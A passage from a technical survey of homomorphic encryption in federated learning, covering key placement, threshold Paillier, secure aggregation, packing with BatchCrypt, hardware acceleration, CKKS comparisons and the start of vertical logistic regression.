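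The shared key is the weak point. If one participant gives it to the server, the server can decrypt every contribution it has received and apply the division above. With a hundred hospitals, the privacy of all their patients depends on the least trustworthy hospital, or on the one with the worst computer security. The participants also need separate secure connections to the server, since any participant could decrypt contributions it intercepts from another.

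A participant can learn about the others without the server's help. If it downloads the parameters just before and just after another participant's contribution, the difference between the two versions is that contribution. The server could make this harder by adding up a round of contributions before it releases new parameters.

### Leaving the key with the server

Some recent designs give the private key to the server that receives the encrypted updates, the arrangement that protects data owners least. *EdgeDetect* (Mohammad, 2026) describes a system in which small devices jointly train a model to detect network attacks. Each device reduces every number in its update to +1 or −1, encrypts the results with Paillier, and sends them to the server. The server multiplies the ciphertexts and decrypts only the sums.

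But the server also generates the key pair, keeps the private key, and receives each device's ciphertexts separately, so it can decrypt any of them. Mohammad presents the encryption as protection against an honest-but-curious server, but nothing stops such a server from using the key. Encryption still keeps outsiders from reading the updates, but an ordinary secure connection would too.

The reported traffic savings also seem to leave out the encryption. EdgeDetect reduces a 450-megabyte update to 14 megabytes, which matches storing each number in one bit instead of 32. But the algorithm encrypts each number separately, and a Paillier ciphertext with the system's 2,048-bit modulus takes 4,096 bits, so the encrypted update would take about 58 gigabytes.

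*SafeLM* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) applies the same method to fine-tuning language models. Its server processes the updates "after decryption", which suggests that it has the private key in this system too. The paper claims that the updates stay confidential even if an attacker takes full control of the server, but that can be true only if the key is somewhere else. Although *SafeLM* is meant for a very different kind of model, it reports the same main results as *EdgeDetect* for accuracy, traffic reduction and resistance to gradient inversion, so it adds little independent evidence.

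SafeLM's server doesn't need to see individual updates. After decryption, it takes the median of the participants' values for each parameter to limit the influence of saboteurs. When every value is +1 or −1, the median is the majority vote, which can be worked out from the sum. For example, if five participants' values add up to 1, three sent +1 and two sent −1, so the median is +1. Someone other than the server could hold the key, decrypt the sums and pass them to the server.

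In *Encryption-Compatible Clustered Federated Learning via Distributed Expectation-Maximization over Metadata*, Ben Ali, Péninou and colleagues (2026) keep the key away from the server. Their system sorts participants into groups with similar data and trains a separate model for each group. Each participant passes its records through a network with random weights and averages the outputs for each class. It encrypts these averages with Paillier and sends them to the server with its choice of group. The server adds up the ciphertexts within each group and returns the encrypted totals. The participants decrypt the totals and divide by the number of members to find the centre of each group. Each then chooses the group with the nearest centre for the next round.

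The server learns who belongs to which group but cannot read the averages. As in Phong and colleagues' system, if one participant gives the server the key, the server can read everyone's averages. If a group has only one member, the other participants can see that member's data, because the group's total is the member's own data.

Ben Ali and colleagues use Paillier only for these summaries. For the larger of their two networks, a summary has 5,120 numbers, while the model has 11.2 million parameters. They consider Paillier too resource-intensive for encrypting the whole model, so the model updates need another form of protection.

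### Splitting the key, or doing without one

It is safer to divide the private key so that no party can decrypt anything alone. *Efficient Protocols based on Probabilistic Encryption using Composite Degree Residue Classes* (Damgård, 2000) proposed such a threshold version of Paillier's scheme for electronic voting, and Damgård and Jurik developed it further in 2001.

It uses a slightly different decryption method. Whoever sets up the system computes a number d that is a multiple of λ and leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. For the small key from the first section, with n = 35 and λ = 12, d is 36. Raising a ciphertext to the power d removes the random factor, because d is a multiple of λ, and keeps the message m unchanged, because d has remainder 1. The result is 1 + mn modulo n².

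Suppose three hospitals receive 5, 11 and 20 as their shares of d, which add up to 36. They want to decrypt 181, the encrypted sum of 4 and 9. Each hospital raises 181 to the power of its share modulo 1,225, and the results are 76, 531 and 526. Multiplying these partial results adds the exponents, so the product is 181^36, which is 456 modulo 1,225. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 35 gives the sum, 13. No hospital has revealed its share, and none could have decrypted the sum alone.

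With shares like these, decryption fails if one hospital is offline. To let any two of the three decrypt, the setup can hide d = 36 as the constant term of a line with a random slope, such as 36 + 5x. The hospitals receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 41, 46 and 51. Two points determine the line, so the first two hospitals' shares give d as 2 × 41 − 46 = 36. These hospitals can therefore decrypt by squaring the first one's partial result and dividing the square by the second's. One point alone does not reveal d. Curves of higher degree require more hospitals to cooperate, which protects better against collusion but tolerates fewer absences.

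A trusted party can create the key, hand out the shares and delete the primes, or the hospitals can generate the key jointly with a slower protocol. The hospitals also have to check what they decrypt, because a dishonest server could submit one hospital's ciphertext in place of the sum and disguise it by rerandomising it. If all the hospitals receive all the ciphertexts, each can multiply them together and confirm that the product matches the server's ciphertext.

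Another method, secure aggregation, reveals only the sum without using homomorphic encryption. In the version by Bonawitz and colleagues (2017), each pair of participants agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose three hospitals have the values 4, 9 and 2. The first and second share the mask 10, the first and third share 7, and the second and third share 20. They send 4 + 10 + 7 = 21, 9 − 10 + 20 = 19 and 2 − 7 − 20 = −25. The masks cancel in the total, which is 15. If a participant drops out, the others can help the server reconstruct the missing masks. Masking is much faster than Paillier. In Ben Ali and colleagues' tests, masking 11.2 million parameters took less than a tenth as long as encrypting 5,120 numbers. But masks normally cancel only among the participants of one round, while a server can store Paillier ciphertexts and add them up later.

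| Where the private key is | Who sees the sum | Who can read one participant's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| With the server (Mohammad) | the server | the server alone |
| With every participant (Phong and colleagues, Ben Ali and colleagues) | the participants | the server with any one participant |
| Split among the participants (Damgård) | whoever combines the partial results | as many participants as the threshold requires, if they have the ciphertext |
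| Nowhere (cancelling masks) | the server | the server with enough participants to reconstruct the masks |

### What the sum reveals

Even if nobody can decrypt an individual contribution, somebody eventually reads the sum. With two participants, each can subtract its own gradient from the sum to get the other's. In a group of ten, nine participants can pool their gradients and subtract them from the sum to get the tenth's.

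The sum of several owners' gradients is the gradient for one large batch containing all their records. Dividing a weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore still gives a weighted mix of everybody's inputs. If the server sees the sum and chooses the parameters, Diana and colleagues' attack should in principle also work on the combined batch. The server would not know which owner each recovered record came from, but a medical record may itself identify the patient.

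Differential privacy, described in the previous section, can limit what the sum reveals about any one person. In federated learning, each participant first shrinks any update that exceeds a maximum length, so that no single update can dominate the sum. Random noise is then added in proportion to that maximum.

A server can add the noise to a Paillier ciphertext, but if it also sees the decrypted sum, it can subtract the noise. To prevent this, each participant can add a little noise before encrypting. If a hundred participants each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 10, and each participant knows only its own part. Participants that collude can subtract their own parts, so the noise from the others must be enough by itself.

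EdgeDetect claims a privacy level of ε = 1, but its noise has a standard deviation of only one hundredth of the maximum length of an update. The usual calculation for a single release at ε = 1 requires noise hundreds of times as large, and training releases a new sum in every round, so the noise adds very little protection.

Daly and colleagues describe Google's earlier system for Gboard, its Android keyboard, which combined secure aggregation with noise from the devices. In the new system, phones upload encrypted training data instead of gradients. Secure enclaves, the sealed areas of a processor described earlier, manage the decryption keys and release them only to programs that Google has published in a log open to everyone. The training program runs inside other enclaves and adds the noise there.

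Because the program has all the data before training starts, it can use each phone's data equally often and at the widest possible intervals, which makes the models more accurate at the same level of privacy. Phones also no longer have to compute gradients, which had limited the size of the models. In effect, the key holder is now a piece of hardware, and users have to trust its manufacturer. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current enclaves have known security limitations.

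### Sabotage under encryption

Encryption also protects participants who want to ruin the model. Such a participant might reverse the sign of its gradient, multiply it by a large number, or train on false labels. The server cannot compare the gradients and discard suspicious ones because it sees only ciphertexts.

In Phong and colleagues' system, a saboteur can even replace the whole model by decrypting the current parameters, subtracting them from the ones it wants, and uploading the encrypted difference. SafeLM's median limits the damage from extreme values, because a 1,000 encrypted in place of +1 still counts as only one high value. If the key holder decrypted only the sums, that 1,000 would outweigh the other votes. Zero-knowledge proofs that every value is +1 or −1 would prevent this, but a saboteur could still vote the wrong way on every parameter.

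In some systems, participants report the length of their own gradients so that the server can spot unusually large ones, but a saboteur can lie. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, Qin, Yang and Tang (2025) have two servers, which must not collude, measure the gradients without seeing them. "Byzantine" participants may behave in any way.

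Each participant adds a random mask r to its gradient g and sends g + r to the first server. The second server knows the masks and has the Paillier private key. It also has a small set of trusted data, on which it computes a reference gradient. To find the length of g, written ‖g‖, the servers use the identity

‖g‖² = ‖g + r‖² + ‖r‖² − 2(g + r)·r.

The first server can compute the first term and the second server the second. The last term depends on numbers from both servers, so the second server encrypts the mask and sends it to the first. The first server computes the dot product under encryption, just as a server scores encrypted features with a linear model. The second server decrypts the result.

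Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) and the mask is (10, 20), so the first server has (13, 24). The three terms are 745, 500 and 2 × 610, so the gradient's squared length is 745 + 500 − 1,220 = 25 and its length is 5.

The servers also compare the gradient's direction with that of the reference gradient. If the reference is (4, 3), the first server computes 13 × 4 + 24 × 3 = 124 and the second subtracts 10 × 4 + 20 × 3 = 100. The difference, 24, is the dot product of the gradient and the reference. Dividing it by the product of their lengths, 5 × 5, gives a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the gradients point in almost the same direction.

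The second server uses these measurements to decide how much each gradient counts:

- A gradient with the opposite sign, (−3, −4), has a similarity of −0.96. Any gradient with a negative similarity gets a weight of zero.
- A gradient six times too large, (18, 24), has the right direction but a length of 30. The server scales it down to the length of the reference gradient, so it counts no more than the honest one.

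The second server then sends the weights and the weighted sum of the masks to the first. The first server uses the weights to sum the masked gradients, then subtracts the weighted sum of the masks to get the weighted average. It never sees an individual unmasked gradient, and the second server learns only each gradient's length and its similarity to the reference.

Encrypting a mask for every parameter would take too long, so the servers measure the length of a compressed version of each gradient. They multiply each masked gradient by a random matrix that turns millions of numbers into a few thousand while roughly preserving the length. For the largest network tested, with 11.2 million parameters, the compressed gradient has 10,000 times fewer numbers. The second server can encrypt the compressed masks before training starts because they do not depend on the data.

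Qin and colleagues tested the system with 100 participants on three sets of images. On the two sets where they compared defences, accuracy stayed stable under every attack tested, even when 40% of the participants were saboteurs. Of the other defences, only FLTrust, the unencrypted method the system is based on, did as well. But the tests used a 512-bit modulus, a size that researchers first factored in 1999. If the first server factored the modulus, it could read the compressed masks and subtract them to get compressed versions of the gradients. At a secure key size, the encrypted steps would take much longer than the paper reports.

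The defence also depends on the trusted data. If a hospital treats patients whom the trusted data does not represent, its honest gradient may point away from the reference. The second server would then give that gradient little or no weight, and encryption would prevent anyone from inspecting it to find out why.

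## Cutting the cost: BatchCrypt, hardware and lattice-based encryption

A gradient value normally takes 32 bits. With a 2,048-bit modulus, its Paillier ciphertext takes 4,096 bits, which is 128 times as many. For a model with a million parameters, each participant uploads 512 megabytes per round instead of 4, and downloads an encrypted sum of the same size. At 100 megabits per second, each transfer takes 41 seconds.

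The encryption takes much longer than the transfer. Every ciphertext needs a fresh r^n mod n², which takes about 3,000 multiplications of 4,096-bit numbers. *BatchCrypt* (Zhang, Li et al., 2020) timed python-paillier on a cloud server with 16 virtual processors. At the measured speed, a million gradients take 21 minutes to encrypt and almost 7 to decrypt. Lengthening the key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplied the encryption time by 5.3, and going on to 3,072 bits multiplied it by another 2.7.

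Zhang and colleagues also profiled FATE, an open-source federated learning framework from the Chinese bank WeBank. FATE encrypted each gradient separately, and participants spent about 80% of each round encrypting and decrypting, and less than 0.5% computing gradients. WeBank told the researchers that the overhead of encryption was too high for most of its applications, which used unencrypted gradients instead, for example between departments of one company.

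### Packing many gradients into one ciphertext

A Paillier message can be as long as the modulus, so a 32-bit gradient leaves almost all of the space unused. Packing fills that space by placing several numbers side by side in one message, each in its own slot. Adding two packed messages adds the numbers slot by slot, as long as no sum overflows into the next slot.

Suppose ten participants each send 16-bit values. The sum in any slot is less than 10 × 65,536 = 655,360, which fits in 20 bits, so each slot needs 4 spare bits. A 2,048-bit modulus has room for 102 20-bit slots. The ciphertext takes about 40 bits per gradient, a little more than the original 32. For the million-parameter model, the upload shrinks from 512 megabytes to 5 and the encryption time from 21 minutes to 13 seconds.

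Phong and colleagues had packed gradients this way three years before BatchCrypt. Zhang and colleagues worked out how to round the gradients, handle negative ones and prevent overflow without harming the model.

The rounding step is called quantisation. BatchCrypt maps the range from −α to α evenly onto the whole numbers from −65,535 to 65,535. With α = 0.5, for example, a gradient of 0.1 becomes 13,107. BatchCrypt rounds values that fall between two whole numbers up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, so small gradients aren't always rounded to zero.

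Gradients beyond α are clipped to α or −α, so a small α cuts off the largest gradients, while a large one makes the steps coarse. BatchCrypt chooses a separate α for each layer. It assumes that a layer's gradients follow a bell curve, estimates the curve's width, and picks the α with the smallest expected squared error from clipping and rounding together. To estimate the width, the server needs each participant's smallest and largest gradient in every layer, which it receives unencrypted. These values reveal little about a layer with thousands of parameters, but they would reveal the gradients of a layer with only one or two.

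Negative numbers need care because the server can't see where one slot ends and the next begins. BatchCrypt stores them as most processors do, by counting down from the top of the range. In decimal, with four digits for each value, −3 becomes 9997. A spare digit in front, initially 0, catches the carry. Suppose one participant packs −3 and 7, and another packs 5 and −10:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
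| First participant | 0 9997 | 0 0007 |
| Second participant | 0 0005 | 0 9990 |
| Sum | 1 0002 | 0 9997 |

If we ignore the spare digits, the sums are 2 and −3, as they should be. The participants don't need to know how many values went into each sum. They would if they had made every gradient positive by adding a constant, because they would have to subtract that constant once for each participant.

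BatchCrypt also widens the range it maps onto whole numbers in proportion to the number of participants, so that even nine gradients of the maximum size add up to a valid value. Without this step, a sum can overflow, and two sign bits in each slot then show whether it was too high or too low. With the sign bits and two padding bits, a slot takes about 20 bits, and the experiments packed 100 gradients into each ciphertext. Two padding bits can absorb the carries from only four participants. With nine, a carry can reach the next slot, but it changes the value there by at most two steps out of 65,535.

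Zhang and colleagues tested BatchCrypt with nine participants in Tokyo, Hong Kong, London, Virginia and Oregon. The table gives the time for one training round.

| Model | Parameters | One gradient per ciphertext | BatchCrypt | No encryption | Reduction in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, images of clothing | 101,770 | 212 s | 9.1 s | 5.5 s | 66-fold |
| AlexNet, small photographs | 1.25 million | 2,726 s | 38.5 s | 9.8 s | 71-fold |
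| LSTM, text by Shakespeare | 4.02 million | 8,777 s | 94.6 s | 12.8 s | 101-fold |

BatchCrypt made the rounds 23, 71 and 93 times as fast. The smallest model gained the least because encryption had taken up a smaller share of its time and its small layers filled the ciphertexts less fully.

BatchCrypt hardly changed accuracy. The clothing classifier reached 88.4% instead of 88.6%, though it needed 68 passes through the data instead of 40. The photograph classifier reached 74.0% with or without BatchCrypt, and the text model's loss was slightly lower with it. Rounding to 8 bits doubles the number of gradients per ciphertext, but the photograph classifier then reached only 71.5% and the text model's loss almost quadrupled.

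From these figures, Zhang and colleagues projected the time and cost of complete training runs. Training AlexNet with separately encrypted gradients would take 13 months and cost about $84,000 in cloud fees. With BatchCrypt, it would take five and a half days and cost about $1,200. Training without encryption would take a day and a half.

In BatchCrypt, the participants store the model's parameters and use the server only to add gradients. By contrast, the server in Phong and colleagues' system stores the encrypted parameters and adds gradients to them each round, so the slots eventually fill up and a participant has to decrypt and re-encrypt all the parameters. Because BatchCrypt's participants see the decrypted sum of the gradients, they can also use training methods such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter and needs operations that Paillier lacks.

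### Where packing stops working

Packing works for addition, but raising a packed ciphertext to a power multiplies every slot by the same factor. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude vertical federated learning, where each party multiplies encrypted values by its own features.

A packed multiplier can get round this for a single dot product. For example, the numbers 3 and 4 can be packed as 3,004, with three digits each. Raising the ciphertext to the power 5,002 changes the message to 3,004 × 5,002 = 15,026,008. The middle slot holds the dot product, 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 26. The outer slots hold the separate products 15 and 8, so the server has to blind them before anyone decrypts the result. The exponent grows with the number of features, so this method reduces traffic but saves little computation.

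Comparing lists of bits is a better fit. *Batched Paillier-Based Hamming-Distance Computation over Binary Embeddings* (Litchev and Ouyang, 2026) describes a search system that represents each document by 512 bits and looks for the documents whose bits differ from the query's in the fewest places. Each bit gets a two-bit slot, so a whole document fits in one ciphertext. Adding the query 1, 0, 1 to the document 1, 1, 0 gives 2, 1, 1. A 1 appears wherever the two lists differ, so the key holder decrypts the sum and counts two differences. The key holder can also subtract its query from the sum and read all the document's bits, so the method is safe only if the key holder owns the documents.

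### Faster encryption and decryption

Packing reduces the number of ciphertexts. Other methods make each ciphertext faster to produce or decrypt, and all can be combined with packing.

When g = n + 1, g^m simplifies to 1 + mn, so only the random factor r^n needs an exponentiation. Because this factor doesn't depend on the message, a participant can compute a stock of random factors while it waits for the server, then encrypt each gradient with two multiplications. It must use each factor only once.

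The sender can also shorten the exponent. In a variant by Damgård, Jurik and Jesper Buus Nielsen, the sender raises a fixed number to a random power about half as long as n, which roughly halves the work. Litchev and Ouyang choose the primes so that decryption needs an exponent of only about 280 bits, and they replace the exponentiations in encryption with tables. One 32-megabyte table holds powers of g for every possible byte in every position of the message. Another holds 256 precomputed random factors, and each encryption multiplies together 14 of them picked at random.

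These shortcuts may weaken the encryption. Litchev and Ouyang give no security proof for either, and every random factor is now a product of numbers drawn from the same 256. The special primes are also a concern because the powers of g repeat after about 2^140 steps modulo each prime, and finding a repeat reveals a factor of n. In principle, a square-root search could find one in about 2^70 steps, whereas factoring a 2,048-bit modulus directly takes about 2^112.

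Decryption has a shortcut with no such drawback, because it changes only how the key holder does the arithmetic. The key holder knows p and q, so it can find the message's remainders modulo p and q separately and combine them with the Chinese remainder theorem. For p, it computes

m mod p = L_p(c^(p−1) mod p²) · e_p mod p,

where L_p(u) = (u − 1)/p and e_p is a constant that it works out once, the inverse of L_p(g^(p−1) mod p²) modulo p.

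The ciphertext 181 from the first section encrypts 13 with p = 5 and q = 7. For p, 181 is 6 modulo 25, and 6⁴ is 21. L_5(21) = 4 and the constant is 2, so the product is 8, which is 3 modulo 5. For q, 181 is 34 modulo 49, and 34⁶ is 36. L_7(36) = 5 and the constant is 4, so the product is 20, which is 6 modulo 7. The only number below 35 that is 3 modulo 5 and 6 modulo 7 is 13.

The exponents and the numbers are half as long as in ordinary decryption, so each of the two computations takes about an eighth of the work, and together they take about a quarter. The computations are also independent, so they can run in parallel on two processors.

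### Processors, graphics cards and custom chips

A single exponentiation is hard to split up because each multiplication depends on the result of the previous one. But a participant with thousands of gradients has thousands of separate exponentiations, which hardware can run in parallel.

Recent Intel server processors can work on eight numbers at once. Intel's *Accelerating Secure Compute for the FATE Framework* (2022) reports that this made exponentiation with 2,048-bit numbers 4.7 times as fast as with GMP, the standard library for large numbers. The open-source library described in Kim and Jin's *Intel Paillier Cryptosystem Library* (2022) combines this parallel processing with Chinese remaindering and the shorter random exponent. An accredited laboratory certified that it complies with the ISO standard, and FATE has offered it as an option since version 1.10.

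Graphics processors can handle far more at a time. Litchev and Ouyang encrypted 10,000 messages on a desktop computer with an AMD Ryzen 7 processor and an NVIDIA RTX 3080 graphics card, using a 2,048-bit modulus. The table gives the average time per message.

| Method | Hardware | Encryption | Decryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Paillier | processor | 10.5 ms | 6.9 ms |
| Tables and short exponents | processor | 0.65 ms | 1.07 ms |
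| Ordinary Paillier | graphics card | 0.27 ms | 0.22 ms |
| Tables and short exponents | graphics card | 0.023 ms | 0.035 ms |

The graphics card alone made encryption 40 times as fast, and the card and the tables together made it 454 times as fast. As Litchev and Ouyang point out, better software would narrow the gap, since the first row ran on one processor core and used neither the g = n + 1 shortcut nor Chinese remaindering. Encrypting a single message would take longer than these averages suggest, because the card is efficient only with large batches.

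Other groups have built dedicated circuits. Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Optimization and Implementation of the CRT-Paillier Decryption Algorithm for Enhanced Performance*, merged two of the constants in Chinese remaindering, which halves the number of multiplications after the exponentiation. They implemented this on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. Their design decrypts with a 2,048-bit key in 0.577 milliseconds, and its throughput is between 1.16 and 313 times that of earlier designs. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *FLASH*, estimated that their FPGA accelerator for federated learning would run 23.6 times as fast if it were built as a custom chip.

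Faster hardware speeds up encryption but doesn't make ciphertexts smaller. Litchev and Ouyang's fastest setup could encrypt a million gradients separately in 23 seconds, but sending the ciphertexts at 100 megabits per second would take 41 seconds.

### Encrypting only some of the parameters

Participants can also save time by leaving part of the model unencrypted. *SenseCrypt* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has each participant encrypt only the parameters that seem to matter most. It multiplies each parameter by its gradient to estimate how much the model's error would change if the parameter were zero. Each participant encrypts the parameters with the highest estimates, up to a limit that depends on the speed of its processor and connection, so that slow devices don't hold up the others. Paillier suits this design because the server can add one participant's unencrypted number to another's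 encrypted one, so participants don't have to select the same parameters.

Training took 81% to 89% less time than with every parameter encrypted separately, a five- to ninefold speedup. BatchCrypt achieved a much larger speedup over the same kind of baseline, though in different experiments, and it encrypts every gradient.

To test the protection, Li and colleagues ran an attack that infers the labels in a participant's batch. When participants encrypted as little as 5.7% of one model and 3.1% of another, the attack was much worse at counting how often each label occurred than without encryption. They report scores only for labels, so the results don't show whether an attacker could recover the images.

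A simple calculation suggests that partial encryption can leave images exposed. In the digit-recognition network from the previous section, with 784 pixels and 128 units in the first layer, one image produces 100,352 first-layer weight gradients. Each is the product of a pixel and a number specific to the unit. If a participant encrypts a random 90% of them, the server can still read about 10,000 products of 784 + 128 = 912 unknowns, which is enough to work out almost every pixel, apart from the image's overall brightness. A single readable bias gradient usually reveals the brightness too. Encrypting the most sensitive gradients instead of random ones makes the calculation harder, but the unencrypted gradients still depend on the same pixels. A batch of several images adds more unknowns.

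SenseCrypt also leaks information in the first round, when participants send all their sensitivity scores to the server unencrypted so that it can group participants with similar data. If the server knows the starting parameters, it can divide each score by the corresponding parameter to get the size of the gradient, even for gradients that the participant encrypts. Li and colleagues propose adding noise to the scores, but only as an option.

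Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning*, looked for a mathematical guarantee. They proved that an attacker's expected squared error in reconstructing a record is at least

k / (D(1 − z)S/σ² + P).

Here k is the number of values in the record, D the number of parameters and z the fraction of them that the participant encrypts. S measures how strongly the most revealing unencrypted gradient responds to the data, σ is the standard deviation of noise added to the unencrypted gradients, and P reflects what the attacker already knows about typical records.

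Encrypting the most revealing gradients makes sense because it reduces S in the formula. The guarantee also depends on the noise, because the bound approaches zero as σ does. In the experiments, training tolerated a fixed σ of only about one millionth.

Large models are hard to protect this way. For two of the three models tested, the bound stayed low until participants encrypted about 90% of the parameters. The larger of the two, ResNet-18, has 11.2 million parameters, so encrypting 90% of them still leaves 1.1 million gradients readable, far more than the 3,072 numbers in each image. A low bound doesn't prove that an attack will succeed, but it means the theory guarantees little protection. Encrypting 90% of the parameters also saves only a tenth of the work of encrypting them all.

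### How CKKS packs numbers

CKKS, a lattice-based encryption scheme, achieves the same saving differently, by encoding a list of numbers as one polynomial. A polynomial with N coefficients has room for N/2 numbers. Adding or multiplying two such polynomials adds or multiplies the lists slot by slot. Packed Paillier cannot multiply lists this way.

The arithmetic in CKKS also takes much less computing power. Paillier raises numbers thousands of bits long to huge powers, while a CKKS implementation splits its coefficients into pieces that fit in 64-bit registers and uses only ordinary multiplication and addition.

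The results are approximate because encryption adds small random errors to the coefficients. The scheme's security depends on these errors, and CKKS treats them like rounding errors and never removes them. For example, if the scale is one million, 0.25 becomes 250,000. Decryption might then return 250,003, which decodes to 0.250003. A larger scale makes the decoded error smaller. With lists of 8,192 numbers and a scale of 2^40, *A Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption Approach to Confidential Federated Kaplan Meier Survival Analysis* (2024) reports a precision of about nine or ten decimal digits. Each of its ciphertexts takes up 1.8 megabytes.

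### Paillier and CKKS on the same data

In the system by Ben Ali and colleagues, participants send encrypted summaries of their data so that the server can help sort them into groups. The researchers timed this step with both Paillier and CKKS. They wrote their own C++ version of Paillier, with a 2,048-bit modulus and one number per ciphertext, and used the TenSEAL library for CKKS, with N = 16,384 and a scale of 2^50.

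The table shows the results for a summary of 5,120 numbers. The middle row is calculated from their timings and assumes 16-bit values packed into slots. With their 100 participants, each slot needs 7 spare bits, so 89 values fit in a ciphertext and a summary takes 58 ciphertexts.

| Scheme | Encryption | Decryption | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paillier, one number per ciphertext | 58.3 s | 37.9 s | 2.50 MB |
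| Paillier, packed (calculated) | 0.66 s | 0.43 s | 0.03 MB |
| CKKS | 0.009 s | 0.002 s | 0.70 MB |

Without packing, Paillier is about 6,500 times slower to encrypt and its ciphertexts are more than three times as large. With packing, it is still about 70 times slower, but its ciphertexts are about 25 times smaller. The smaller size makes up for the slower arithmetic only on connections slower than about 10 megabits per second.

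A CKKS ciphertext is the same size however few numbers it holds. A summary of 840 numbers took 0.70 megabytes in CKKS and 0.41 megabytes in Paillier, even without packing. A single number would still take 0.70 megabytes in CKKS, but only half a kilobyte in Paillier.

Encrypting a complete model of 11.2 million parameters with CKKS took 10 seconds, and decrypting it took 2.6. Ben Ali and colleagues did not time Paillier on the whole model. With packing, Paillier encryption would take about 24 minutes at their measured speed, or about half a minute at the speed of Litchev and Ouyang's graphics card running ordinary Paillier. The packed Paillier ciphertexts would take up 64 megabytes, and the CKKS ciphertexts about a gigabyte. At 100 megabits per second, the CKKS upload would take 80 seconds and the Paillier upload 5, so Paillier on a graphics card would finish encrypting and uploading first.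 That advantage would shrink if the CKKS parameters were chosen for additions alone, because much of a CKKS ciphertext's length makes room for multiplications.

Ben Ali and colleagues also checked whether the errors in CKKS affected the grouping. They scored how well the groups matched the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. On four sets of images, the score fell by 0.02 or less. On a set of tissue images, where the groups were harder to tell apart, it fell from 1.00 to 0.85. Scores in that test varied by 0.17 between runs, so part of the drop may be due to chance. With Paillier and nine decimal places, the results were identical to those without encryption.

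In ordinary training, CKKS adds little to the computing time. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) found that encryption and decryption together took 0.9% to 3.4% of the running time, and local training took almost all the rest. When Zhang and colleagues profiled FATE with unpacked Paillier, encryption and decryption took most of the time and local training took little.

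Lowering the precision of gradients helps CKKS less than it helps *BatchCrypt*, which can fit more gradients into a ciphertext by giving each one fewer bits. With 8-bit values and ten participants, each gradient takes a 12-bit slot and a ciphertext holds 170 gradients. A CKKS ciphertext has the same number of slots whatever the precision, and *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) concludes that combining CKKS with lower-precision gradients brings no benefit. The same work gives the size of CKKS keys as about 420,000 bytes, whereas a Paillier public key takes 256 bytes.

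### Which scheme suits which task

CKKS is the better choice for long lists of numbers on an ordinary network, and for any task that multiplies each number by a different factor or multiplies encrypted numbers together. Packed Paillier makes sense when the connection is slow or expensive, the values need few bits and the server only adds them. Unpacked Paillier is reasonable for a few numbers, such as the score of a linear model, or when the result must be exact and the parties want short keys.

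Okamoto–Uchiyama encryption, a 1998 scheme whose modulus n has the form p²q, also supports adding encrypted numbers and is faster than Paillier. It works modulo n instead of n², so with a 2,048-bit modulus a ciphertext takes 256 bytes instead of 512. Multiplying numbers half as long takes about a quarter of the time, which makes encryption about four times as fast. Decryption works modulo p² alone and takes about a seventh as much work as Paillier decryption with Chinese remaindering. But messages must be smaller than p, which has only about 680 bits, so a ciphertext holds 34 slots of 20 bits. That is about 60 bits of ciphertext per gradient, compared with 40 for Paillier. Okamoto–Uchiyama is therefore better when each number is encrypted separately, but Paillier produces less traffic when the numbers can be packed.

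Overflow in Okamoto–Uchiyama can also expose the private key, because a message larger than p wraps around at p, which is secret. Suppose p were 1,009 and somebody encrypted 1,500. The key holder would decrypt 491, and anyone who saw that result could subtract it from 1,500 to get p, and so the private key. Overflow in Paillier reveals nothing about the key, because messages wrap around at n, which is public.

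If all participants hold the private key, as in *BatchCrypt*, they gain little from public-key encryption. *FLASHE* (2021) replaces it with a symmetric scheme that uses one secret key to encrypt and decrypt but still lets the server add ciphertexts. In FATE, it lengthened training by at most 6% and added no traffic. Public-key encryption is worth the overhead when the parties that encrypt must not be able to decrypt, for example when two companies hold different information about the same customers and only one may see the labels.

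## Logistic regression across two organisations

A bank knows which of its customers failed to repay a loan, and a retailer knows what many of the same people buy. A model trained on both kinds of data might predict defaults better than one trained on the bank's data alone, but the two companies may be unable or unwilling to share their records. Vertical federated learning trains such a model while the data stays where it is. The parties hold different features of the same people, and usually only one party has the labels. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that WeBank works with invoicing agencies in this way to model the financial risk of its corporate clients.

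Neither company can compute a gradient from its own records alone, because a customer's score depends on features from both companies and the error also depends on the label. Each could do so if they held the same features for different people. Hardy, Henecka and colleagues (2017), from the group behind python-paillier, built a complete system for this case and described it in *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution*. A third party, the coordinator, holds the private key. The researchers assume that all three parties are honest-but-curious and do not collude.

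### Matching the records

The companies must first find their common customers without showing each other their customer lists. The two companies rarely use the same ID numbers, and names and addresses contain typing errors. Hardy and colleagues mention a census in which exact matching would have missed a quarter of the true matches.

Each company therefore turns a customer's name, date of birth and other identifiers into a code of zeros and ones. It splits the identifiers into short overlapping pieces, uses a hash function to assign each piece to positions in the code, and sets those positions to 1. "Smith" gives sm, mi, it and th, while "Smyth" gives sm, my, yt and th, so the codes for the two names share about half their ones. If the other identifiers agree, the complete codes are still very similar.

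The coordinator compares every code from the bank with every code from the retailer and pairs the most similar ones. It then tells each company how to reorder its rows so that paired customers are in the same position. Many rows have no partner, so the coordinator also sends both companies an encrypted mask, which is 1 for each matched position and 0 for the others. Neither company can read the mask, so neither learns which customers they share. If one company were a clinic, for example, a match would reveal that somebody is a patient there. The company with the longer list does learn a little, because it has to drop its surplus rows and so finds out that those customers have no match.

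The coordinator sees all the codes. Hardy and colleagues warn that such codes are open to attack if the companies use insecure settings or hash too few identifiers.

### Replacing the logistic loss

For a customer with features x and a label y of 1 or −1, logistic regression measures the error as log(1 + e^(−ys)), where s = θ·x is the score and θ is the list of coefficients. The gradient of this error contains a sigmoid, which Paillier cannot compute on an encrypted score. Hardy and colleagues therefore use the first terms of the Taylor series around zero:

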